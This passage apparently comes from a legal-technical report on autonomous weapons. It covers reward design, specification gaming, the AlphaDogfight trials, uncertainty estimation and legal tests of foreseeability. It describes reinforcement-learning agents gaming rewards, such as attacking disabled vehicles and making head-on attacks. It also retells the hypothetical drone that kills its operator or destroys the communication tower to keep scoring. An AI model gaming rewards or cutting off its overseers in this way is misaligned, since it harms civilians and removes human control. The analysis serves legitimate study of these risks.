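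### Paying for destroyed vehicles

A loitering munition might be trained with a reward of 10 points for each armoured vehicle it destroys. Working tanks move, hide and shoot back, but broken-down tanks do not, so a policy that seeks out wrecks earns more. A wreck offers no military advantage, so any civilian harm expected from attacking it would be excessive. If the engineers stop rewarding attacks on wrecks, the next easiest targets that still earn 10 points are vehicles that have stopped for other reasons, such as an armoured ambulance loading the wounded or a tank whose crew are climbing out to surrender.

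Ukraine has tried something similar with people. Under its e-points scheme, drone units submit video of their hits to earn points, which they spend on equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence quotes the defence minister as saying that "the more targets they destroy, the more points they earn". According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. One soldier complained to the BBC that units deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled, and spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. This is a single account, but the scoring rules would lead anyone to expect such behaviour. In Verkkouutiset's *Ukraina muutti droonitaistelun peliksi*, a drone brigade's chief of staff, who supports the scheme, admits that the points don't always measure effectiveness and sometimes measure intensity.

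The scheme's designers did consider surrender. According to the same article, a pilot earns 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and 120 for capturing one with a drone. A pilot therefore earns more points on average by attempting a capture whenever the chance of success is above one in ten, and by killing otherwise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a video, submitted for points, in which a soldier throws up his hands and starts to run as the drone reaches him. The reporters could not verify the footage, and it doesn't settle whether he was surrendering, in which case the law would have protected him. A count of soldiers killed doesn't record whether they were surrendering.

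Drone pilots also have orders, officers and consciences. A policy in training has only the points, and this makes it a much purer case of the problem. (Engineers who teach software to dogfight have to choose what to pay for, too.)

### A nearly right reward

A reward can put outcomes in the right order and still lead a weapon to make the wrong choice when its target is uncertain. Suppose the crew value destroying a tank at 10, bringing the munition home unused at 5, and hitting a farm tractor at 0, while the engineers' reward gives 10, 2 and 0. The munition then finds an object under a tarpaulin that has a 40 per cent chance of being a tank and is otherwise a tractor. Attacking has an expected value of 4 on both scales, so a munition that maximises its expected reward will attack, although by the crew's values it should return unused.

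If the chance of a tank is 40 per cent, attacking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the crew, less than the 5 for going home. Under the reward, attacking is also worth 4 but going home is worth only 2, so the policy learns to attack. The crew would want it to hold fire unless the chance of a tank was above 50 per cent. By undervaluing going home by three points, the engineers unintentionally lowered that threshold to 20 per cent.

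*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves how general this problem is. It calls a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks any policy above one that is truly better. When policies may act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. Training with a hackable proxy won't necessarily find the misranked policies. If the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, useful proxies that aren't hackable always exist, so narrowing what a weapon can do also makes its reward easier to get right.

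### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known military example of specification gaming describes events that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for blocking strikes, because training had rewarded it for destroying sites. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower instead.

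After a summary by the Royal Aeronautical Society spread on social media, the Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that Hamilton then said he "misspoke". According to the Society's correction, which PolitiFact quotes, he had described a thought experiment from outside the military. The Irish Times (2023) had already reported the story as a test, with the denial further down the article.

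The account provides no evidence about how drones behave, because there is no simulator, reward or number of runs, and nothing to repeat. It is weaker than the legend of the tanks and the weather, which may at least be based on a real network.

Hamilton's scenario is a decent thought experiment, but it depends on details that the retellings leave out. The policy could learn to attack the operator only if the simulator contained an operator whom a missile could kill and the reward function gave points for sites destroyed without approval. If only approved strikes earned points, killing the operator would prevent the policy from earning any more. The scenario therefore requires a rule that strikes are allowed unless the operator objects, which is a design choice that a reviewer can ask about. Hamilton maintained, in remarks that Air Force Times (2023) also carried, that nobody would need to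 run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He is right, but his claim covers only the type of failure.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

There is a strong case that specification gaming is foreseeable to developers. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, and METR and others have documented more since. An engineer who in 2026 rewards a policy for destroying vehicles, without asking which vehicles are easiest to destroy, has ignored a well-documented hazard.

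Specification gaming is also unusually easy to catch if the simulator contains the loophole, because the faulty behaviour earns high scores and reviewers can ask to watch the best-scoring flights. They can also read the reward function, which may be only a few lines long.

Specification gaming may even be preceded by a warning during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score, obtained by probing the model directly, that rises about 40 training steps before gaming does and predicts how bad it will get. But the paper counts an answer as gaming when it earns at least 0.8 on the reward used in training and less than 0.1 on the true reward. Engineers building a weapon could not identify gaming this way, because if they had the true reward, they would train on it.

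The argument against foreseeability is that a designer may not be able to predict the particular failure. Krakovna and colleagues trace many examples to unintended assumptions about details that "simply never occurred to the designer". They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole where a weaker one would have produced something close to the intended behaviour. So the absence of failures under an earlier training method is only modest evidence that a newer one will be free of them.

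A developer also cannot easily rely on a rate of loophole exploitation measured elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit them in one setting did not predict what it did in another, even for loopholes of the same kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling the results of different tests into a single rate. As with shortcuts, testers can measure a rate only for the loopholes they have thought of.

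Goal misgeneralization is harder to foresee than specification gaming. The training scores are good, the best flights look correct, and a lawyer who reads the reward function will find nothing wrong with it. A reviewer can ask what was always true in the simulator, such as the enemy having the strongest radar signal. Each answer suggests a test in which that condition is false. Some of the answers will be conditions the engineers have never noticed.

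A commander is worse placed than either. She will probably never see the reward, and if a munition has flown correctly over ten front-line rectangles, she cannot tell from those flights that it was following the loudest signal all along. The developers had most of the knowledge that might have prevented the strike on the airport. Whether their knowing the type of failure is enough in law is a separate question.

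## Reinforcement-learned air combat: AlphaDogfight and Air Combat Evolution

Reinforcement learning sometimes produces tactics that no engineer programmed, often called *emergent behaviour*. A critic of autonomous weapons can argue that a weapon that invents its own tactics will do things nobody foresaw, so nobody can anticipate and limit its effects, and using it is unlawful. After a bad strike, an army could use the same premise to argue that nobody is to blame, because nobody could have known. Both arguments assume that people can't predict behaviour that nobody programmed.

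Dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft, is the best-documented military case in which to check that assumption. From 2019, DARPA had companies train software agents to fly F-16s, first in a simulator and later in a real jet. The agents adopted an attack that American pilots' training rules forbid. One company published its reward equations, so anyone can check how much of its agent's behaviour followed from them.

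### The trials of August 2020

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) aimed to get pilots to trust automation in combat, using dogfighting as the test problem. The AlphaDogfight Trials were held in preparation for it. Eight teams, from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, had less than a year to train an agent, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contests. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contests in detail.

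The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 over 20 fights. Its agent then won all five fights against "Banger", a National Guard pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, published in The War Zone, counts 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), written by the developers of Lockheed Martin's agent, reports that their agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

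The simulator made the agents' job much easier than real combat would. It supplied the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Nobody fired a gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone stretching forward from its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, at a rate of

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500,

where d is the distance in feet. An aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck", lost the fight. The pilot felt none of the g-forces, which spared him some pain but also took away cues he was used to. The software did have to respect the F-16's own limits, so it could not win by pulling turns that would break a real aircraft.

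DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the trials. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said more bluntly in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed."

### How the agents learned to fight

An untrained agent flying at random will almost never get its opponent into a cone that narrow, so it earns no points and training has nothing to reinforce. The developers worked around this in two ways, both of which affected how the agents later behaved.

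APL and Heron both chose their agents' training opponents carefully. APL used *self-play*, in which an agent fights copies of itself. It stored older copies of the agent and drew opponents from them, mostly the more skilled ones. Whenever the newest agent won a large enough share of its fights, a copy of it was added to the store. The agent therefore always had an opponent about as good as itself, without any human examples to learn from. Heron used a "league" of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, the winning agent, Falco, trained against them in billions of dogfights over about five weeks.

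Some developers use self-play because it may produce something new. In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), researchers at two Brazilian aeronautics institutes, expected self-play to generate tactics "never seen before".

The other way was *reward shaping*, which gives points for intermediate steps such as turning towards the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that it often encourages behaviour the designers did not intend, which is how specification gaming starts. APL preferred a series of gradually harder tasks where it could.

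Lockheed Martin relied heavily on shaping. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, has two layers. At the bottom are three policies that each learned to fly the whole fight under a different reward:

- the control-zone policy tries to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent can do nothing about it;
- the aggressive shooter goes for the close shots that do most damage;
- the conservative shooter values a hit equally at most distances, and works harder to avoid long-range hits on itself.

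Each of the three policies took up to a month to train. The engineers then froze them and trained a fourth policy, the selector, which switches control among the three up to ten times a second. The selector trained against 30 other agents, some built to imitate rival teams, and against PHANG-MAN itself.

### The attack that training rules forbid

Heron's agent won mostly by flying straight at its opponent and hitting it before the two aircraft passed each other. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". According to the Navy commander, training rules prohibit these attacks because the jets may collide, so most pilots never acquire the habit. The commander adds that the shot is unlikely to hit anyway, because the pilot has about three seconds to aim while also trying to avoid the other aircraft.

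Air Force training rules keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and restrict the angle from which they may shoot to 135 degrees. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger, the human pilot, thought the agent had exploited his trained reluctance to fly where he might hit something. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* gives the same explanation.

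The agents had broken a peacetime safety rule that nobody had given them. The rule wouldn't apply in a real fight, and nothing in IHL forbids shooting at an enemy fighter from the front. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous system take that shot on an enemy.

GTRI, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which entered one of the losing agents, says that Heron's AI learned the attack on its own. That is true in the sense that no one wrote it down. Whether anyone could have predicted it is another matter, and here Lockheed Martin's equations help. They use two angles. The *track angle* is 0 when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent. The *adverse angle* is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when it is directly in front. Putting these values into the published formulas gives the points for position alone:

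| Where the agent is | Track angle | Adverse angle | Control-zone policy | Both shooter policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 0° | 0° | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose, pointing at it | 0° | 180° | −1 | 0 |

The shooters' position formula only subtracts points for not pointing at the opponent, so the best possible score is zero. The formula leaves out the adverse angle, and as a result, Pope and colleagues write, the shooters "learn to attack from all sides, including head on". Anyone who could read the formula and noticed the omission could have expected head-on attacks before training began.

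Heron trained Falco with different rewards, so the table doesn't explain Falco's behaviour. But both teams trained for the same simulator, and its scoring also ignored the direction of an attack. Human pilots avoid head-on gun attacks because they may collide and because the aim is hard to hold. The simulator did not penalize passing too close, and it gave the software exact information to aim with. Two companies with different designs both produced agents that attacked head on, which suggests that the scoring favoured head-on attacks.

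Javorsek said the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that his team had not considered. Arguing from published equations that the tactic was foreseeable involves some hindsight. Still, the likely causes are ordinary features of the simulator, and a fighter pilot shown a list of them in 2019 would have had a fair chance of predicting the tactic.

### A weakness in the reward

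PHANG-MAN's behaviour in the final was harder to predict. It scored 7 per cent more hits than Heron's agent, but from farther away, where a hit does less damage. Within about 800 feet it seemed to break off its attack and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent continued to attack.

Pope and colleagues suspect that the agent gave away fights it had nearly won because two of their training choices taught it to plan for long fights. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten, to get more shooting into each practice fight, and had never shown the agent how much health its opponent had left.

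The reward suggests a further cause. The points for a hit shrink at close range, while the penalty for taking one does not. For two aircraft pointing straight at each other, the selector's formula works out as follows:

| Distance | Damage per second in the simulator | Points for hitting | Points for being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 0.60 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | +2.5 | −5.0 |
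| 800 feet | 0.88 | +0.09 | −5.0 |

At 800 feet, a hit did more damage than at either of the longer distances, but the agent earned almost no reward for landing one. This would give an agent a strong incentive to move away from that range during training. That is an inference from the reward formula, and nobody has tested it by retraining the agent with a different one. The formula existed before the final, and anyone could have calculated the reward at 800 feet in a few minutes, but nobody had a reason to try that distance. The engineers had tuned the rewards over many rounds, with a former pilot and an Air Force officer watching playbacks, but they did not remove the weakness before an opponent exploited it.

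### From the simulator to a real F-16

In December 2022 the ACE developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a specially modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew the aircraft several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that the adversaries and weapons in those flights were simulated. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16.

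The Air Force's own account is Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from meeting. The distance was still four times the separation that the training rules require, a limit the agents of 2020 had routinely broken. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch that could disconnect the AI independently, but they did not have to use it during the dogfights.

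The Washington Times (2024) reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won the dogfight. The omission was reasonable for a programme about trust, because pilots would have learned little from a win about whether they could safely fly next to the machine.

Across the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which shows how quickly engineers could correct the problems they found. The software that fought in September 2023 therefore differed from the version that flew in December 2022, so the flights were not 21 trials of one system. A reviewer who wanted to rely on them would have to find out which flights used the final version.

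### Writing the rules into the training

The agent that beat Banger had not trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, but it had to follow them for the flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says that the AI followed all the training rules in the 2023 dogfights, though the claim appears to rest on the programme's own account. Kohler doesn't explain which rules the agents had learned and which another part of the aircraft enforced.

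Lockheed Martin trained its agent to stay above the simulator's hard deck, or minimum altitude, by deducting points when it flew too low. The penalty starts at around 1,400 feet and reaches almost its full 4 points at 1,200, which leaves a margin above the real limit. In tests of 300 fights, the version that the company entered in the final never lost by hitting the deck. A version with the same reward but one day less of training did so three times. In earlier trials, Heron's agents hit the deck in almost half of their defensive fights, so the company concentrated on eliminating these crashes for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger drew Heron's agent down towards the deck, but the agent stayed above it.

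So a penalty can make a violation rare, and sometimes very rare, but the number has to come from testing each version. The alternative is to let separate software block any command that would break a limit, whatever the learned policy outputs. The Test Pilot School tested something in this direction in April 2026. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes enhanced safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from violating operational limits that its users set. (A minimum distance from another aircraft is easy to write as such a limit. "Do not attack an aircraft that is no longer fighting" is much harder.)

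An Air Force test pilot noted in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries, and flew only air-to-air missions. The 2023 flights were therefore good evidence that a learned agent could handle real aerodynamics near a real pilot, but poor evidence of how it would behave if it had to find for itself an enemy that was trying to mislead it.

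### After ACE

The demonstrations continued into 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. That May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

In 2026 the agents began to use real sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports eight flights in which an infrared sensor tracked a T-38 jet and sent its location to an AI agent flying the X-62A. Across those flights, the agent flew the X-62A into position for an intercept 27 times. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data. The figure of 27 comes from the manufacturer, which does not give the number of attempts. Everyone involved also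 knew that the target was a T-38.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 of the ordinary operational type, fitted with a conversion kit under a programme called VENOM. A pilot in the cockpit can hand control to the agent or take it back with a switch. These aircraft will be used in ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which focuses on multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. The test pilot's paper lists partial information and concept drift among the conditions planned for study in AIR. These conditions are much closer to the failures described in earlier sections than anything in the 2020 trials. DARPA's outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, conceded that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

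European companies have run similar tests. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that an agent from the German company Helsing had flown a Gripen E fighter, with a safety pilot aboard, in beyond-visual-range exercises, including against a crewed Gripen.

Much less has been published about safety than about milestones. The main safety finding is still that nobody had to use the switch in the 2023 dogfights. Kohler gives no count of training-rule violations or of times an agent flew differently than it had in the simulator. A lawyer would learn more from those counts than from another successful intercept.

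### What people could predict about the manoeuvre

The critic conflates two kinds of surprise. A new tactic surprises the opponent and perhaps the designers, but the legal requirement concerns whether harm is foreseeable, above all harm to people who are not the target. The result of the fight comes between the tactic and the harm, and it is hard to predict for separate reasons.

People could have foreseen the head-on attack as a type of tactic, though not the instant of each turn, and no rule of IHL requires them to foresee that. It is fair to call such a tactic "emergent" if the word means that nobody programmed it, but misleading if it suggests that the tactic had no traceable cause, since it resulted from a reward and a simulator that people wrote. A developer who trains agents by self-play in the hope of new tactics would also struggle to argue later that nobody could have expected them.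 The weakness at 800 feet is a better example for the critic, because experts looked at the reward repeatedly and missed it. But they had written the reward themselves, so the oversight was more a failure to check than something inexplicable.

### What they could predict about the result

The version of PHANG-MAN that entered the final won 191 of its 300 test fights against three opponents, lost 57 and drew the rest. It then lost 16 of 20 fights to Heron. The test results fairly estimated its performance, but only against opponents like the three the team had picked, and developers do not choose the opponents a weapon meets in war.

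The outcome of a single fight was unpredictable even with complete knowledge of the agent. Pope and colleagues found that the same network with the same inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. Each difference was around one part in a million, but the agent acted 50 times per simulated second, and the differences accumulated until they changed the aircraft's position and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team had to round the network's inputs and outputs to make it behave consistently across machines.

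This uncertainty has some legal weight, because proportionality compares expected civilian harm with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. If a commander can't say whether her aircraft will probably win, her estimate of the advantage is poor. But commanders have always sent pilots into fights they might lose, and a poor estimate hardly matters when the fight threatens no civilians, because there is no harm to weigh against the advantage.

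### What they could predict about everyone else

AlphaDogfight provides no evidence about effects on third parties because the simulator contained only two aircraft and the ground. Nothing in PHANG-MAN's inputs or reward represented an airliner. Each fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, or in a draw after 300 seconds, so no agent encountered a pilot descending by parachute, whom Article 42 of Additional Protocol I protects from attack. On the day of the final, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, asked to be told when the AI could "consistently discriminate between combatants and non-combatants".

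In a gun fight over open sea, a commander could predict the effect on third parties fairly well, even if every turn the agent made surprised her. The agent can shoot only at what is within 3,000 feet of its nose. If she has checked that the airspace is empty apart from the enemy, the people at risk are the two crews and anyone beneath the wreckage and stray shells. Distance limits who can be harmed, as the walls did for the tunnel drone. Her forecast would be different over a city, even with the same agent and tactics.

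That comfort shrinks as the programmes move beyond visual range. A missile reaches much farther than a gun, into airspace that nobody on the scene has looked at, and the agent may have only a sensor track of its target. A warm object at a distance could be a fighter or a business jet. As with the seeker, the question is how often the system mistakes one for the other and under what conditions, which dogfight results don't measure.

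## Unknown unknowns and the legal test of a foreseeable failure

An air-combat agent that has only a sensor track to go on could hold fire when it is unsure whether the track is a fighter or a business jet. That rule protects the business jet only if the agent's uncertainty estimate is high when it would otherwise mistake the jet for a fighter, and sometimes it won't be. An *unknown unknown* is a failure condition that the designers did not identify and for which the model's uncertainty estimate is low. After such a failure, lawyers have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen it, even though neither the test reports nor the machine's outputs pointed to it.

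### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or chance in what the sensor records, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. At long range, for example, a tank and a lorry may produce the same dozen pixels in a thermal image. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or better models could reduce. A seeker trained on very few images of tanks in snow would have this kind of uncertainty.

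A single score of 0.5 could reflect either kind. To separate them, engineers often train several copies of a model and compare the scores that the copies give to the same image. They can measure the uncertainty in a score p by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is one half, as with a coin toss, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average score is the total uncertainty. The average of the copies' separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is whatever remains.

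| Scores for "armoured vehicle" from two copies | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 100% and 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A crew who saw only the average would treat the first two pairs alike. In the 50–50 pair, the copies agree that the image is ambiguous, and another photograph from the same camera would probably leave them there. In the 100–0 pair, each copy gives a definite answer and one of them must be wrong, so more training images could settle the matter. (The aleatoric part is irreducible only for a given sensor. If engineers add a radar to the camera, the dozen ambiguous pixels may stop mattering.)

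If the object in the last row is really a diesel generator, both copies are certain and wrong, yet the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, the same as for a tank in full view. This is because the figure measures how far the copies disagree, and two copies trained without examples of generators may make the same mistake.

It would be convenient if unfamiliar objects got middling scores, but a model can easily give them extreme ones. Take a seeker that uses a single measurement, heat, on a scale where the civilian vehicles in its training data measure 2 to 4 and the armoured ones 6 to 8. Training might produce

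score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(heat − 5))).

A car at 3 scores 0.02 and a tank at 7 scores 0.98. A generator at full load measures 12, hotter than anything in the training data, and scores 0.999999. A second copy with slightly different numbers, 3 and 5.2 in place of 2 and 5, gives the generator a score even closer to 1, because both formulas continue the trend on the armoured side. A real seeker has millions of parameters and behaves less neatly, and engineers have methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs. Even so, its copies can still make the same mistake together.

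Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns", because people know that some will happen. Each condition that causes one remains an unknown unknown until somebody thinks of it or it happens. He argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used in its development. The image of the generator could be complete, relevant and accurate, because the camera worked perfectly, but not aligned with the development data.

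Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two errors. If testing showed that a camera might mistake trees for civilians, soldiers would know to look for that error in battle. If an infrared sensor mistook the heat of several clustered radiators for people, and this had never come up in testing, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over.

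### What the law expects people to know

No article of the Protocol defines a foreseeable failure. Several standards bear on it, and they apply to different people.

The proportionality rule covers harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, but it does not specify whose expectation counts. The usual answer comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted the general whose corps had besieged Sarajevo. According to the ICTY's summary of the judgement, the test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, drawing sensibly on the information available at the time, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

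A commander can't defend herself by saying she never read the documentation for a weapon's seeker, because a reasonably well-informed person would have read it. But under the test she isn't responsible for facts that nobody in her position could have found out.

The test depends on the information available to the person using the weapon, not to the weapon itself. The Future of Life Institute describes an invented case in which an autonomous weapon mistakes a house for a sniper's nest and fires a rocket-propelled grenade at it, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area knew that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper, but nobody had programmed the weapon to account for this. If the commander could have asked those soldiers, the information about the glare was available, even if the weapon's designers knew little or nothing about it.

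Reviewers still judge a weapon by its "normal or expected use", a phrase from the 1987 commentary on the Protocol that the ICRC quotes in its guidance on Article 36. A crew that launches a munition at the right kind of area, for the right kind of target, is using it normally, even if the area contains an object that the engineers never photographed.

Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for subordinates' crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 86(2) of the Protocol, it applies if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, uses a "should have known" standard for military commanders. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes reference tools for war-crimes lawyers, lists as relevant both evidence that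 the person had the means to obtain information about the crimes and evidence that they failed to obtain it. Because a munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, the rule applies to a commander only through the people who launch it.

Criminal guilt usually requires a high degree of foresight. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, also consider a lower standard, *dolus eventualis*, which requires only that a person is aware of a risk and accepts it. An International Criminal Court chamber endorsed that standard in 2007, but later chambers have rejected it. In Galić's case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also applied a lower standard than Article 30, treating reckless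 attacks on civilians as wilful.

An attack may also be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime. Article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. So there are at least two tests of whether a failure was foreseeable, one for finding a breach of the law and one for convicting a person, and they can give different answers.

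### The generator behind the hospital

The loitering munition from the earlier examples is searching its ten-by-five-kilometre rectangle for armoured vehicles. One corner contains a field hospital of twelve tents, which the Protocol protects from attack. The hospital is on the commander's map, but she left it inside the search area because, according to the documentation, the seeker never mistook a tent or a parked lorry for an armoured vehicle.

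A diesel generator is running on a trailer behind the tents. No image used to train or test the seeker showed one. The seeker gives it a score of 0.999 and the munition dives, killing fourteen patients and nurses. Whether this was foreseeable depends on whether foreseeing means knowing the specific failure, the type of failure or the failure rate.

### If only foreseeable instances count

On the narrowest reading, the argument runs:

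1. People are at fault for a failure only if they could have foreseen it.
2. To foresee a failure, they must be able to foresee that it will happen in this attack, to this object.
3. Nobody could have foreseen that this munition would strike this generator.
4. So nobody is at fault.

The third premise is true of the generator, and of almost any failure of a learned system that its developers fielded in good faith. The second premise, that foresight requires such knowledge, is the weak one. If it were true, a commander who shelled a barracks beside a block of flats would not count as expecting any civilian harm, and the proportionality rule would hardly ever apply to artillery, which is not how anyone reads the rule.

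The narrow reading is much more accurate for criminal law. Under the Rome Statute, an attacker commits the crime of causing excessive civilian harm only by launching the attack "in the knowledge that" it will cause such harm. Nobody involved with the generator had that knowledge, so a court would be right to acquit them. Kwik and Van Engers worry that users and designers could escape liability under this rule because opaque software keeps them ignorant.

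They illustrate this with Michael Coscia, a trader whom an American court convicted of manipulating markets with an algorithm that placed false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that did this. If he had asked only for profit and a learning algorithm had discovered the trick, proving intent would have been far harder. An army that rewards a policy for destroying vehicles, without checking how it does so, is in a similar position to that hypothetical trader.

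### If a foreseeable type is enough

The broadest reading reaches the opposite result:

1. People can foresee a failure if a reasonable person would know that failures of its type occur.
2. Every reasonable person in the business knows that learned seekers sometimes misidentify objects missing from their training data.
3. So the strike on the generator was foreseeable.
4. Nobody may use a weapon if they can foresee that it might hit protected people.
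5. So nobody may use a learned seeker anywhere near protected people.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a harm they couldn't specifically anticipate. But all autonomous systems fail, and that may be a basis for anticipating harm even without knowing when or how it will happen.

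The fourth premise can't be right as it stands, because it would make every howitzer unlawful. The law bans excessive expected harm, which depends on how much harm a weapon might do and how likely that harm is. Kwik and Van Engers report a legal view that a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" of its performing in an unforeseeable way. This can look like the fourth premise, but it also depends on likelihood, because it allows a remote possibility of unforeseeable performance.

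The first premise has a different problem. Anyone can define the type broadly or narrowly enough to reach the verdict they want. "Something missing from the training data" covers most of the world, and an engineer who knows only that it is a hazard doesn't know what to test. "Hot machinery that isn't a vehicle" is much narrower. An engineer who knows that the seeker depends on heat could list generators, pumps, field kitchens and radiators in an afternoon, then photograph them.

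A sensible way to limit the broad reading is to count a type of failure only if someone who knew about it would have known what to do differently. By that measure, the developers of the seeker have a case to answer and the crew probably don't. The measure still leaves some room for hindsight, because after any accident an investigator can describe a type that fits it. The useful evidence is therefore whether anyone had listed that type, or an obviously similar one, before the launch.

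### If a bounded rate is needed

The middle reading begins with what the commander has to do before the attack:

1. She must compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, and choose the less harmful of the means available to her.
2. For both tasks she needs an upper limit on how often the seeker will strike the wrong object, and some idea of what such a strike would do.
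3. A limit is useful only if the evidence for it covers the conditions of this attack.
4. If she has such a limit and the harm would not be excessive even at the limit, a failure within it is comparable to a stray shell. Without one, she can't make the comparison and shouldn't attack as if she had.

Howitzers pass this test, but the M-87 Orkan rocket launcher did not when Serb forces fired it at Zagreb. Kwik and Van Engers recount that the tribunal regarded the Orkan as indiscriminate because its characteristics meant no one could aim it at specific targets in the city. No one had to predict where each rocket would land. They also cite the argument that a single malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful, because lawyers should judge the weapon on its overall performance.

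All the difficulty lies in the third premise. Let f be the rate of false detections on the kinds of object that the engineers tested. Let u be the share of objects in the search area that belong to other kinds, and g the seeker's false-detection rate on those, which nobody knows. The overall rate is

(1 − u)f + ug, which is at most f + u,

because g can't exceed 1. Say f is one in 1,000 and the rectangle contains 2,000 objects that aren't armoured vehicles. If the tests covered all of them, the commander should expect two false detections. If 30 of them are generators, she could get 32.

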